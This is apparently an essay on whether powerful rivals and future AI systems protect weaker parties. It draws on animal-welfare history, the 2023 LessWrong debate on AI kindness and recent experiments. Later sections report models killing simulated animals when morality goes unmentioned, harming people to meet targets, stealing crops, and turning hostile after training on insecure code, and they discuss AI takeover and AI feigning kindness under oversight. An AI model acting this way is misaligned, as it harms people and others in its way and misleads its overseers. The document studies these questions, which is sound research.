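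Cell-grown meat might eventually pass that test, because it consists of real animal cells. American regulators first allowed companies to sell it in 2023. It remains expensive to make in quantity, and by the end of 2025 seven states, including Florida and Texas, had banned or suspended its sale, partly to protect ranchers. People who profit from factory farming can keep it going even if cell-grown meat would remove the reason for the harm.

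If substitutes succeeded, farmers would stop breeding most farmed animals, as they stopped breeding horses when tractors arrived, and people would keep only the few they liked having around. That would be a great improvement for chickens, whose lives are so bad that many people think it better not to create them. It is a less comforting precedent for people, who want to go on existing as well as be treated well.

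## Does rivalry among the powerful help those they do not need?

Rivalry among powerful groups has usually harmed the animals caught up in it. Competition has made it harder for farmers to afford better treatment for their animals, whaling fleets have raced one another for the last big whales, and armies have eaten or sold the wildlife they came across. In most of the exceptions, rivals kept each other off a piece of land or agreed to leave alone something none of them badly wanted. These exceptions matter to anyone who hopes people would be safer among many competing AI systems than under one.

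### Britain's ban on sow stalls

A farmer who treats animals better than competitors do usually has higher costs, and a law removes that disadvantage only among the farmers it covers. Britain banned stalls, the narrow crates for pregnant sows, from January 1999. The rest of the EU did not follow until 2013, according to the UK government's *Level playing field for UK pig farmers*. In the meantime, foreign farmers could keep sows in stalls and sell the pork in Britain. Even after 2013, EU rules allowed stalls for the first four weeks of pregnancy.

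The British pig industry shrank quickly. The UK had 780,000 breeding sows in 1999 and about 470,000 a decade later, according to the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *The English pig industry* (2009). Britain produced 84% of its pig meat in 1998, but by 2008 it imported more than half.

The ban explains only part of this. Swine fever, foot-and-mouth disease and expensive feed also hit British farmers, and each British sow raised about 21 piglets a year, compared with 26 in Denmark. In 2006 a kilogram of pig meat cost 108.2 pence to produce in Britain and 91.3 pence in Denmark, a difference of 16.9 pence. The industry estimated that higher welfare standards added 6.4 pence, while Compassion in World Farming thought that getting rid of stalls added only 2 pence. On these figures, the standards account for somewhere between

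2 ÷ 16.9 ≈ 12% and 6.4 ÷ 16.9 ≈ 38%

of the difference. Farmers also had to convert their buildings. In 1991 the government had expected the change to cost the industry about £9 million, but a trade magazine later put the bill at £323 million. The committee concluded that the early ban was a significant factor in driving many farms out of business, which seems fair even if the industry exaggerated the running costs.

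The government had told farmers that the market would reward them for their higher standards. They got slightly better prices than foreign competitors, but not enough to cover the extra cost. The editor of Pig World, the same trade magazine, recalled that big retailers went on importing from countries that used stalls. The government believed that world trade rules did not allow it to block pork imports over production methods.

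The ban still helped sows, because the 470,000 that remained could turn around. Many of the other 310,000 would have lived in stalls without the ban, so replacing them with foreign sows in stalls reduced the benefit but did not reverse it. The worse damage may have been to later reforms. Britain continued to allow farrowing crates, where sows give birth. When MPs debated these crates, a farming minister brought up the farmers whom cheap imports had ruined after 1999, according to the National Pig Association. The same thing could easily happen again. Faunalytics' *Why The U.K. Should Apply Its Animal Protection Standards To Imports* counts 88 countries that have, or are negotiating, tariff-free access to the British market for animal products, and 84 of them have lower welfare standards.

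### The race for Antarctic whales

Unlike farmed pigs, the whales of the Southern Ocean had no owner, so a crew that spared one was probably leaving it for another crew to kill.

In the 1930–31 season, whalers killed more than 40,000 whales in the Antarctic and produced more oil than they could sell. The British and Norwegian companies that dominated the industry then agreed on limits that cut the catch by about a third. According to the marine biologist Holt in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, they did this mainly to raise the price of oil and keep newcomers out. The benefit to whales was incidental and brief. Unilever, which caught whales and bought most of the oil, broke with the other companies. Germany and Japan sent their own fleets, and in 1937–38 whalers killed 46,000 whales.

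After the Second World War, governments set up the International Whaling Commission and kept a single limit for the whole Antarctic of 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One blue whale counted as one unit, as did two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The treaty did not let the commission divide the total among countries or ships, so each fleet hurried to catch as many whales as it could before officials closed the season.

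Suppose that two fleets of ten boats share a limit of 1,000 whales and catch 500 each. If one fleet adds five boats, it has 15 of the 25 boats and catches 600 whales. If the other fleet then does the same, each catches 500 whales again but has 15 boats to pay for instead of ten. The real fleets behaved much like this, in a contest that Gambell (1993), in *International Management of Whales and Whaling*, calls the "Whaling Olympics". In 1949–50 they used 216 catcher boats to take about 16,000 units, and two years later they used 270 to take the same amount.

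Companies that had spent heavily on ships needed large catches to pay for them, which made the limit hard to lower. In 1954 the commission's scientists thought that 11,000 to 12,000 units might be sustainable, but they recommended 14,500 because they expected governments to reject a bigger cut. Governments did not adopt even that figure until the 1956–57 season. Norway and the Netherlands left the commission in 1959, when the whaling countries could not agree how to share the catch, and for two seasons there was no limit. Five countries divided the quota among themselves in 1962.

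International observers did not sail with the whaling fleets until 1972, and the Soviet Union falsified its catch figures for years. By then whalers had almost wiped out the largest species. Trevor Branch and colleagues estimated in 2004 that the Antarctic blue whale had fallen from about 239,000 animals to about 360.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7 to stop commercial whaling from 1986. Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* credits the vote to countries with no whaling industry, which began joining in 1979 out of concern for the whales. But catches had been falling since the early 1960s, as whales became scarce and expensive to find and buyers turned to substitutes. Most of the countries that voted for the ban therefore gave up little or nothing. The commission's first 20 years suggest that the ban would not have passed while whaling was still a major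 industry, though it is hard to be sure.

The ban on commercial whaling has lasted 40 years. In October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries tried and failed to open a way back to commercial whaling at the International Whaling Commission's meeting in Hobart, as Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports. Norway, Japan and Iceland still hunt whales commercially. Iceland let its whalers kill up to 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales in 2026, but its government plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently, according to Williams's *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (2026).

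A single owner might not have made whales safer. The mathematician Colin Clark pointed out in 1973 that such an owner might profit from killing them all. If 1,000 whales increase by 4% a year, the owner can take 40 a year forever. But if the price held up, selling all 1,000 at once and investing the money at 10% would bring in the value of 100 whales a year. Thompson's AI faces the same choice between a steady tax and plunder. Even if the owner had no rivals, the whales would still have depended on its being patient or caring about them.

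### Wildlife in wartime

Whalers wanted the whales, but people usually fight wars over something other than wild animals. In *Warfare and wildlife declines in Africa's protected areas* (2018), Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle studied 253 populations of large plant-eating mammals, such as elephants and hippos, in 126 protected areas in 19 African countries. They compared how each population changed between 1946 and 2010 with how often armed conflict occurred in the area.

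Populations were stable in peacetime but tended to shrink with as little as one year of conflict in every 20 to 50, and they almost always shrank where conflict was frequent. Conflict reached 71% of the protected areas at some point during those 65 years.

The frequency of conflict predicted the wildlife trends better than any other factor the researchers tested, including drought and the size of the protected area. The number of people killed had no significant effect. Even a minor war can apparently harm wildlife, because rangers leave, guns become easier to get, and soldiers and hungry civilians start to hunt. A study like this cannot prove that war was the cause, since bad government may harm both peace and wildlife. But the researchers also looked at places that had unstable governments and no war, and conflict remained the best predictor, according to Axios' *Animals die from human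 wars* (2018).

*Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife* (Daskin and Pringle, 2022) reports that the number of large herbivores in Mozambique's Gorongosa National Park fell by more than 90% during the civil war of 1977–92, and that several large predators disappeared altogether. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, charcoal producers controlled by militias killed mountain gorillas to undermine the national park that protected them. War also removes the people who defend the animals. More than 150 rangers have died on the job in the east of that country since 1980.

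A study also found that, from 1992 to 2015, tropical areas with conflict lost forest two to four times as fast as peaceful ones, but it did not control for differences in population density.

The losses are often reversible. Few of the African populations died out, and Gorongosa's predators have begun to return, partly because conservationists cleared snares and brought in animals. Nobody in these wars meant to help wildlife, and most of the help came after the fighting stopped.

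### Land that rivals leave empty

War can also keep people away from animals. The explorer William Clark, crossing the American West in August 1806, noted that in the country between warring nations "the greatest numbers of wild animals are to be found". Oregon State University's *Lewis and Clark notes reveal history human impacts* contrasts such places with the more densely populated Columbia Basin, where Clark and Meriwether Lewis found so little game that their party ate some of its horses and 195 dogs.

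In 1999 the paleoecologists Paul Martin and Christine Szuter argued that hunting explained the difference. They identified a "war zone" in what is now Montana, where hunters from rival peoples were afraid to stay long, and a "game sink" further west, where hunters had killed most of the large animals. The Union of International Associations' *Preserving game in war zones* puts the area between the rivals at 46,000 square miles, slightly smaller than England.

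Lyman and Wolverton (2002), in *The Late Prehistoric Early Historic Game Sink in the Northwestern United States*, use this argument to illustrate how hard it is to reconstruct past ecosystems from historical records. The two regions differed in climate and vegetation as well as in hunting, and one expedition's diary is weak evidence about either region. Clark was probably right that game did well in the land between enemies, but nobody knows how much of the difference between the regions was due to hostility.

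The Korean Demilitarized Zone is a better-documented case. This strip of land, about 250 kilometres long and 4 wide, has separated the two Koreas since 1953. Fences, mines and two armies keep almost everyone out, and the zone shelters white-naped cranes, Asiatic black bears and a goat-like animal called the Amur goral. The armies protect these animals without intending to. The refuge has lasted for more than 70 years because the rivalry has continued, and peace could open the land to roads and farms.

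In Colombia, too, armed groups made people leave up to 30% of the forest standing in some areas during the long civil war, because the trees hid fighters and coca fields. After the government and the main rebel group made peace, fires rose by 600% from 2017 to 2018 in protected areas that rebels had controlled. Ranchers, miners and coca growers cleared a great deal of forest during the war, so it was not good for Colombia's forests as a whole. But where armed groups had protected the forest for their own reasons, that protection ended when they left.

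Whether contested land becomes a refuge probably depends on whether the rivals stay out of it. The Korean armies face each other across a fixed line and get their food from elsewhere, while fighters in many African wars moved through the parks and hunted there. Landmines keep hunters away from some places, and *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa* notes that mined land can act as a game refuge, but the paper found that wartime hunting reduced mammal populations in the region.

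### Agreeing to leave Antarctica alone

In December 1959, the year Norway and the Netherlands left the whaling commission, twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty. Four of them, Britain, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union, were among the five countries competing for whales in the surrounding ocean. The treaty, which has held ever since, froze competing claims to the continent, banned military activity there and let each country inspect the others' bases.

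The Antarctic Treaty did not deal with mining. By 1988 its members had negotiated a separate agreement that would have allowed mining under strict rules. Australia, joined by France, refused to bring it into force and pushed for full protection instead, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. The resulting protocol of 1991, in force since 1998, bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

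The Antarctic mining ban has no end date (Australian Antarctic Program, *The Madrid Protocol*), although many people think it runs out in 2048. Until then, the countries with voting rights can lift it only if they all agree, and changing it will still be difficult after that. They reaffirmed the ban at a meeting in Helsinki in 2023, according to Daily Maverick (2024).

This protection was deliberate, and at least some of the motive was concern for the place itself. New Zealand's *Antarctica (Environmental Protection) Act 1994* lists Antarctica's "intrinsic value" as part of its environment. But countries also gave up very little by accepting the ban, since nobody was mining in Antarctica and the ice would make it extremely expensive to start. A mine would also be hard to hide.

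Countries have found it much harder to agree where they can make money now. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, a group of environmental organizations, says in its publication *The Antarctic Treaty* that several proposals for new protected areas have stalled because some countries oppose them. The main disputes are over the sea, where fleets catch krill and toothfish. The mining ban will be tested in a similar way only if mining becomes profitable.

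### Competing for customers who care

Rivals may also treat the weak better to win over people who care about the weak. In 2015 McDonald's promised that within ten years its American and Canadian restaurants would stop using eggs from caged hens. Campaigners pressed other companies to match it, and by the end of 2016 dozens of large restaurant and supermarket chains had made similar promises. These promises made any chain that refused look worse than its rivals. They also gave chains less reason to worry that agreeing would let rivals undercut them, since those rivals had also agreed to pay for cage-free eggs.

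Companies' promises to switch to cage-free eggs worked best where eggs were a small part of what customers were paying for. McDonald's finished the switch in the United States by the end of 2023, two years early. Walmart and Kroger, whose shoppers can compare the prices of two cartons on the same shelf, fell well behind schedule.

British supermarkets were similarly divided over pork. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee found that some required their Danish suppliers to raise pigs for the British market to British standards. The British industry put the extra cost at 5 to 6 pence a kilogram. Other supermarkets bought pork from farms that used stalls.

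The companies mostly wanted to keep their customers and avoid bad publicity. The hens gained because campaigners cared about them and could damage the companies' brands. That gain is likely to last as long as somebody checks that the companies keep their promises, since most of those promises had no legal force.

### When does rivalry help bystanders?

Protection seems most likely to survive among rivals when four conditions hold:

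- It is cheap for each rival.
- The others can see if one of them breaks it.
- A rival that breaks it gains little.
- Somebody with power wants the weaker party protected.

Either the first or the third condition can hold without the other. Giving up stalls added only a few pence to the price of a kilogram of pork, which shoppers could easily afford, but a farmer who avoided the cost could take business from one who could not. The table gives a rough judgment of how far each case met the conditions.

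| Case | Cheap? | Breaches visible? | Little gain from breaking ranks? | Powerful advocates? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British sow-stall ban | Not for farmers | Yes | No | Yes, in Britain | Better lives for British sows, more imports |
| Antarctic whaling before 1972 | No | No | No | Few | Near-extinction of blue whales |
| Whaling ban since 1986 | For most countries | Mostly | For most countries | Yes | Lasting protection, with exceptions |
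| African wars | No | Rarely | No | Few | Declining wildlife |
| Korean Demilitarized Zone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Accidental refuge |
| Antarctic mining ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasting protection |
| Cage-free promises | For restaurants | Partly | For restaurants | Yes | Many hens out of cages |

Wildlife in the Korean Demilitarized Zone needs no advocates because the two armies' fear of each other keeps people out. That makes the zone a poor model, since the animals have no protection if the armies find a use for the land. In the other successful cases, people who cared about animals or wild places had votes, money or government support.

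Seven cases are far too few to test four conditions, and they are not a fair sample. The Korean zone is famous because cranes living among landmines are surprising, as whaling is because it went so badly. Few people write about rivalries that made no difference to animals. The African study is the only case here that covers many populations, whether they grew or declined, and it found that conflict did harm. Even so, Daskin and Pringle wonder whether wars that helped wildlife are as rare as they seem, or whether scholars and journalists have reported fewer of them.

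## Why might AI systems care about people they do not need, or fail to?

Rivals who deliberately protected the weak usually did so because somebody with power wanted them to. Nobody knows whether AI systems would want anything similar for people. The most detailed argument about this was on the online forum LessWrong in 2023, mainly between Christiano and Soares.

### A millionth or a trillionth

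In "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", Soares argued that humans inherited their concern for all kinds of minds from their own history, and that an AI would not acquire it simply by being intelligent. Christiano did not dispute this, but he objected to a stronger claim he found in much of Soares and Yudkowsky's writing, that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for a trivial gain.

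Christiano used "kindness" to mean willingness to spend some share of one's resources on helping existing weaker agents get what they want. Soares called this "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other associations. Christiano estimated that humanity spends much more than a millionth of its resources this way. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, and he could not see what justified so much confidence in a millionfold difference. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thought people would willingly spend more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

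Human spending on animals supports the figure of a millionth, though conservation is imperfect evidence for it. Projects to save particular species cost one or two millionths of world output, but conservationists often care little about what the individual animals want. Pets fit Christiano's definition better. Americans spend about 0.4% of national output on them, and if only a thousandth of that is for the animals' sake rather than the owners', it still comes to four millionths of output.

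Christiano expects some kindness in AI systems partly because preferences form untidily. Suppose an AI has *n* separate preferences, and each has a probability *p* of being a kind one. If they are independent, the probability that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a thousand independent preferences and a *p* of one in a thousand, this is about 63%. If the preferences are perfectly correlated, it stays at one in a thousand. If *p* is one in a billion, a thousand independent preferences give only about one in a million. Untidiness could therefore matter, but nobody has a good way to estimate *p*.

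Untidiness could also give an AI unpleasant wishes. One commenter asked why an AI with a stray wish to help people would not also have a stray wish to dominate them. Christiano answered that an AI has much less reason to become spiteful through training than humans had through evolution. But he listed AI preferences that conflict with human survival as one way an AI takeover could kill people.

He also argued that there would be hardly any selection pressure against such small amounts of kindness. If two AI systems grow at the same rate, except that one gives away a share *k* of its resources in each period, then after *t* periods the giver has (1 − *k*)ᵗ times as much as the other. It falls to half the other's resources after about 69 periods if *k* is 1%, but only after about 693,000 if *k* is a millionth.

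This calculation may be too optimistic because it spreads the burden evenly over time. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay a rapidly industrializing AI by about a month. That delay is almost nothing over the whole future, but it could decide a close race, so competition might remove kindness early on even if competition hardly mattered later.

### Was human kindness an accident?

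Biologists explain much of the helping among animals by its benefits to the helper's genes. In 1964 William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so the help must be worth more than twice what it costs. Helping unrelated neighbours can also pay if they return the favour. Pandas are not relatives in this sense and return no favours, so people's concern for them is probably a by-product of instincts that evolved for dealing with children and allies.

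An AI has no children or tribe, so it may lack the instincts that lead people to care about others. Christiano replied that training also favours kindness, because developers reward AI systems for doing what people like and for seeming kind. He added that people can tell relatives from strangers and still care a little about both, so their concern for strangers does not come only from mistaking them for relatives.

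Yudkowsky doubts that rewarding an AI for kind behaviour would make it kind. People evolved a taste for sugar and fat because these foods kept their ancestors alive, and they later satisfied that taste by inventing ice cream. An AI rewarded for kindness might likewise want something that only resembled kindness during training.

Yudkowsky also thinks that human kindness depended on many accidents. By Christiano's account, these include the need to trade favours, brains too limited to track exactly who owed what, the use of empathy to predict other people, and religion. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the list, arguing that if many different things made humans kinder, other minds would probably have some of them or similar ones.

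The two conclusions rest on different assumptions about how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten causes, and a new mind has an independent, even chance of having each. The probability of kindness is 1 in 1,024 if it requires all ten, but 1,023 in 1,024 if any one is enough. One or two may well be enough for the tiny amounts of kindness that Christiano has in mind. Bonobos have no religion, yet they help strangers without being asked, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why is it nice to be nice?* (2017). But they share most of their evolutionary history with humans, so they are weak evidence about machines.

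In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares made a more specific case against expecting machines to be kind. He suggested that people may understand others using the same mental processes they use to understand themselves, which would make it easy for someone else's pain to hurt them. An AI, however, could predict human pain accurately using processes unrelated to its own aims. Evolution could also have produced the benefits of kindness in other ways, for example by making people reliably honest or easy to read.

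In the discussion of *Niceness is unnatural*, some readers replied that engineers could study the drives that make people nice and build something similar, without repeating human evolution. They may be right, but they concede that kindness might take deliberate work, and Christiano's argument was about kindness that could arise without it.

### How much can one example show?

Humans are the only species known to be capable of building powerful AI, and a single example can mislead. Any species might start from its own quirks and conclude that they are common among intelligent minds.

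Christiano accepts this objection for something like art, since people would hardly ask whether an AI will like art if they didn't like it themselves. But he thinks every species that builds a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI will be kind, even if the species were not kind itself.

Without that bias, one example can count for a lot. Suppose someone is 99% sure that kindness is rare, arising in one mind in a thousand, and gives only a 1% chance to its being common, arising in half of all minds. They then learn that humans are kind. The probability that kindness is common rises to

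(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

The argument from human kindness to AI kindness is weakest in its assumption that humans and AI systems belong to the same population of minds. Christiano summarized Yudkowsky's view as perhaps a 5% chance of kindness in intelligent aliens and roughly none in AI systems trained by current methods. Someone who holds this view can treat human kindness as evidence about aliens but as little evidence about AI. Christiano thought the differences between evolution and training could lower the probability for AI to 50% or somewhat less, but that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

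Soares thinks that once people say exactly how they hope an AI will treat them, they are again describing a narrow target based on what humans want. An AI that grants wishes within some small budget is a fairly simple idea. But an AI that treats people in a way they would find reasonable has to match a standard that comes from human practice, and Soares expects few minds to match it.

### Do people have the disposition themselves?

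Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. He suspects that people who met a young alien civilization would teach it about friendship rather than grant its wishes. Even an act of kindness that takes very few resources may not happen if the powerful party prefers a similar option.

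Christiano answered that most people who wanted to help some creatures would try something else if they found that the creatures hated the help. He thought that helping others in a way they find as bad as death was an unusual failing, which some utilitarians might have.

Dogs provide evidence for both views. Breeders gave pugs faces that people liked but that make the dogs suffer, which is the sort of meddling Soares expects. But many owners do adjust to what a dog evidently wants, even though dogs cannot complain in words. People could object much more clearly, though that would help only if the AI cared about their objections.

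The exchange made Soares slightly more inclined to think that an AI with stray preferences would keep people around and change them to suit itself rather than kill them.

### Could an AI lose its kindness?

An AI that starts out kind might reason its way out of kindness. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expects that the idea of kindness would not hold up when examined by a mind far more capable than a human's. Caring about "existing weak agents" relies on concepts such as "agent" and "preference", which such a mind might abandon. People who stop believing in sky gods don't feel callous for ignoring what the gods want. An AI might similarly see no reason to favour existing people over better ones it could create. Habryka thinks he would more likely than not reach a similar view if he reflected for long enough.

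Christiano doubted that people would give up 99% of their kindness by thinking about it. Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness would avoid a line of thought that led to a result it found horrifying. Habryka replied that the AI might not find the result horrifying, even if people would.

The abolitionists Francione and Charlton are a human example of what Habryka describes. Out of concern for dogs, they concluded that people should let dogs die out, though they would look after every dog now alive. The case of two law professors cannot show what a superintelligence would do, but it does show that careful thought can change what someone thinks is kind without ending their concern for others.

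Whether an AI cares about people it does not need may depend on when it starts to reflect on its own values. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares imagines an AI that is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. If it noticed this, it could extend its kindness to people it can't see, or decide that the whole impulse was a mistake. A reply to the essay suggests that an AI that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would try to protect that value. The danger would be greatest before it reached that point.

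Christiano found a related argument more persuasive. Evolution shaped human kindness while people's ancestors were not very clever. If selection had stayed as strong once they could see when kindness didn't benefit them, it might have removed the kindness. Developers, by contrast, keep training AI systems as they become more capable. Christiano thought this would matter only if kindness lowered a system's score in training, but he granted that enough training that penalized kindness would eventually remove it.

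### Learning from human writing

The exchange was mostly about minds in general, but today's leading AI systems first learn by predicting enormous amounts of human text. They learn what honesty and kindness are early in training, so later training can build on those concepts. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make early humans want to spread their genes, because those humans had no concept of genes.

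In a 2025 essay on how human-like the motives of a safe AI need to be, Joe Carlsmith suggests that early exposure to human concepts makes those concepts more likely to shape what an AI wants, although a system can understand kindness without being kind. He also complains that pessimists treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easier.

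But Carlsmith uses "human-like" narrowly. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would have human-like motives by his definition. He still finds it plausible that AI systems trained by current methods have strange motives. His main hope is that they will follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which they could do without caring about people.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, describes an AI assistant as a character that the underlying model has learned to play from the people and fictional figures in its training text. The paper discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model began to say in unrelated conversations that it wanted to harm people. The same training did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code outright.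 Marks and colleagues argue that training shifts the model towards the kind of character who would behave that way.

If this is roughly right, an AI could become kind by playing a kind character, without needing children or a tribe. The text it was trained on would also matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested fairly small language models and found that training on text about misbehaving AI systems could make the finished models behave worse, while examples of well-behaved systems made them behave better. Marks and colleagues do not know how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from the character, or whether the underlying model might have aims of its own.

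Further training may also weaken what a model learned from people. Human text contains very little reasoning that is far beyond human ability. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that rewarding a model for superhuman work therefore strengthens the parts of it that learned least from human examples. One reply is that the model itself has no values and can keep playing a kind character as it becomes more capable. This question is unsettled and may matter more than anything about human evolution.

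### Would human values be good enough?

An AI that learned its values from people might treat the weak as people do. People pay for a sick dog's operation but also buy pork from pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. They also spend far more on using animals than on protecting them, so a little kindness in an AI would not help people much if its other aims required harming them.

Christiano's answer is much like the optimists' point about abundance. He argues that people kill cows to get something else they want, while a very powerful AI might gain almost nothing by killing people. This argument holds only while the AI gives up little by sparing people.

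Human writing may be somewhat kinder than human behaviour, since nearly half of Americans tell pollsters they would ban factory farming. But it also records many kinds of cruelty, and an AI trained on it could learn to play a cruel character as well as a kind one. Much depends on which character developers train the AI to play and how reliably it stays in that character.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up values from its surroundings in this way. Their book describes aliens who care intensely about having the correct number of stones in their nests. In a companion page, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they predict that at least one reader will take forty-one stones home to make a point. They regard this readiness to adopt stray preferences as a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and tribal life. They add that an AI that did share it might care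 about hell as much as heaven unless something made it favour the ideas people like.

### What evidence would change minds?

Several of the disputed claims are open to testing, at least in part.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A little kindness arises easily | Clever animals only distantly related to humans often help other species at some cost | Only humans and their close relatives do so |
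| Training produces care, not just the appearance of it | AI systems stay kind in unfamiliar situations when they see no sign that anyone is watching | Their kindness stops when it no longer earns rewards |
| Further training leaves kindness in place | It holds steady as developers reward longer and harder tasks | It weakens as that training continues |
| Kindness survives reflection | AI systems that repeatedly revise their own principles keep it | Slightly different ways of revising them lead to very different values |

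The training questions are the most useful to study, because researchers can vary the text and the rewards and see what changes. What counts as treating people well is partly a question of values, so researchers cannot settle it by experiment alone.

It would be hard to test how an AI would behave once it no longer needed or feared people, because current systems depend on people, who can retrain them or switch them off. An AI that understood this would have a reason to seem kind whether or not it was.

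## How do current AI systems treat those who can do nothing for them?

Current AI systems usually spare animals when someone tells them to behave morally, and usually kill them for a trivial saving when nobody does. Researchers have also watched AI systems manage weaker AI systems, book trips that involve animal cruelty and make business decisions that hurt people. These experiments provide some first measurements of how much an AI will give up for a party that can neither reward nor punish it, which the writers who argued about kindness in 2023 had to guess.

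### Driving over a pig or going round it

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models as tractor drivers in a simulated corn harvest. Each model drove two tractors across a pasture containing nine farm animals, nine wild ones, hay bales and rocks. When an animal blocked the route, the tractor stopped and the model had to choose whether to drive over the animal (no extra fuel), swerve (usually 2 units from a tank of 208) or leave the pasture (considerably more). Hitting a rock used 10 units. Each tractor had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything, and none ran out.

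The researchers told the drivers that they would score each team on crops, teamwork and morality. They did not define morality or say that animals counted. In a second version, they left morality out. Both versions asked the models to act as though the shift were real.

| Model | Animals killed, morality mentioned | Animals killed, morality not mentioned | Hay bales crushed, morality mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
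| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | no valid result | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

The percentages are shares of encounters. All nine models avoided at least about 99% of the rocks, so they understood the controls and would give something up to protect a tractor. Sparing animals did not ruin the harvest. GPT-5.6 Terra killed three animals in 712 encounters and still gathered more of its own corn than any other model.

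Leaving out morality raised the kill rate above 84% in all six reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before answering) with valid results in both versions. When morality counted, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that "a pig is a living creature" and swerved, but when morality was left out, it called the pig at the same spot "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". DeepSeek V3.1 questioned in its reasoning whether it was supposed to avoid animals, noted that the instructions mentioned no penalty, and drove on.

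The models could therefore identify what a moral agent would do, but this hardly affected their choices until somebody asked for it. A typical swerve took only about 1% of a tank, so even a weak preference for swerving should have shown up in the version without morality, but very little did. The test may be somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to do what users want, and a user who mentions only corn and teamwork may seem to want only those. But most human drivers would probably go around a pig without being told.

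### Care, caution and instructions

A model that spares animals may care about them or may simply avoid hitting things, and the hay bales help to distinguish the two. Haiku 4.5 crushed 95% of the bales it met but killed fewer than 5% of the animals, which suggests some concern for animals in particular. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided nearly everything, and in its messages to the other driver it treated pigs and bales as much the same sort of obstacle. Although it spared animals almost as often as Terra did, its record is therefore much weaker evidence of care.

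In *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), a model acting as a manager could meet its target by doing something that would hurt a small percentage of people, or miss the target and hurt nobody. In matching cases, which again used furniture for comparison, the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects.

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmless option in 96% of the cases involving people, but it was willing to damage objects in only 13% of the cases involving only objects. GPT-4o protected people in just 44% of cases and sacrificed objects in 97%. It distinguished people from objects more sharply than Claude did, but it also harmed people far more often. While it lasts, caution protects people as well as care for them does, but a developer might train it away if they found the model too cautious to be useful.

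Small changes in instructions also made a big difference to how some models drove the tractor. The researchers had accidentally left in four lines about driving from an earlier version of the game, including details about fuel use and the tractor's ability to flatten what it hit. Without these lines, Gemini 2.5 Flash's kill rate fell from 39% to about 4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 18% to about 3%. The rates stayed low when the researchers replaced the lines with an equally long passage about the weather and radio channels. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the driving rules led the models to act like machine operators following a manual. Most of the models that already spared nearly all the animals changed little.

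Mercy also depended on reasoning. When the researchers turned it off, Haiku 4.5 killed 94% of the animals even though morality still counted.

Every model took corn from the neighbour's field, even though the crop list showed who owned it, and instructing the models to be moral did not noticeably reduce the theft. The tractor stopped for a decision about animals, but never for one about stealing. People who clear a forest rarely have to stop and decide about each parrot, so this is a bad sign for protecting wildlife from industrial expansion.

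### How price changes the choice

A model that gives animals some weight, but less than its other aims, should kill more of them as swerving to spare them uses more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 followed this pattern, killing 17% of the animals when a swerve used 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it used 8. Between 2 and 8 units, each 1% increase in fuel use raised the share of animals it killed by about half a percent. Terra also killed more when swerving used more fuel, but it still spared about 95% of the animals at 8 units. In all, four of the six models tested this way responded clearly to the amount of fuel required.

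*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found a similar response when the weaker party was another AI. The researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with models from four other companies. Nobody knows whether AI systems have welfare, so the study measured only whether models acted as if they cared about it.

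In one experiment, Claude monitored conversations between AI agents and could step in when one abused another, but doing so left other conversations unreviewed. Claude always stepped in when fewer than three would go unreviewed, and did so less often as that number rose towards 200. This pattern comes from the three conversations, out of six, in which the number left unreviewed affected how often Claude stepped in.

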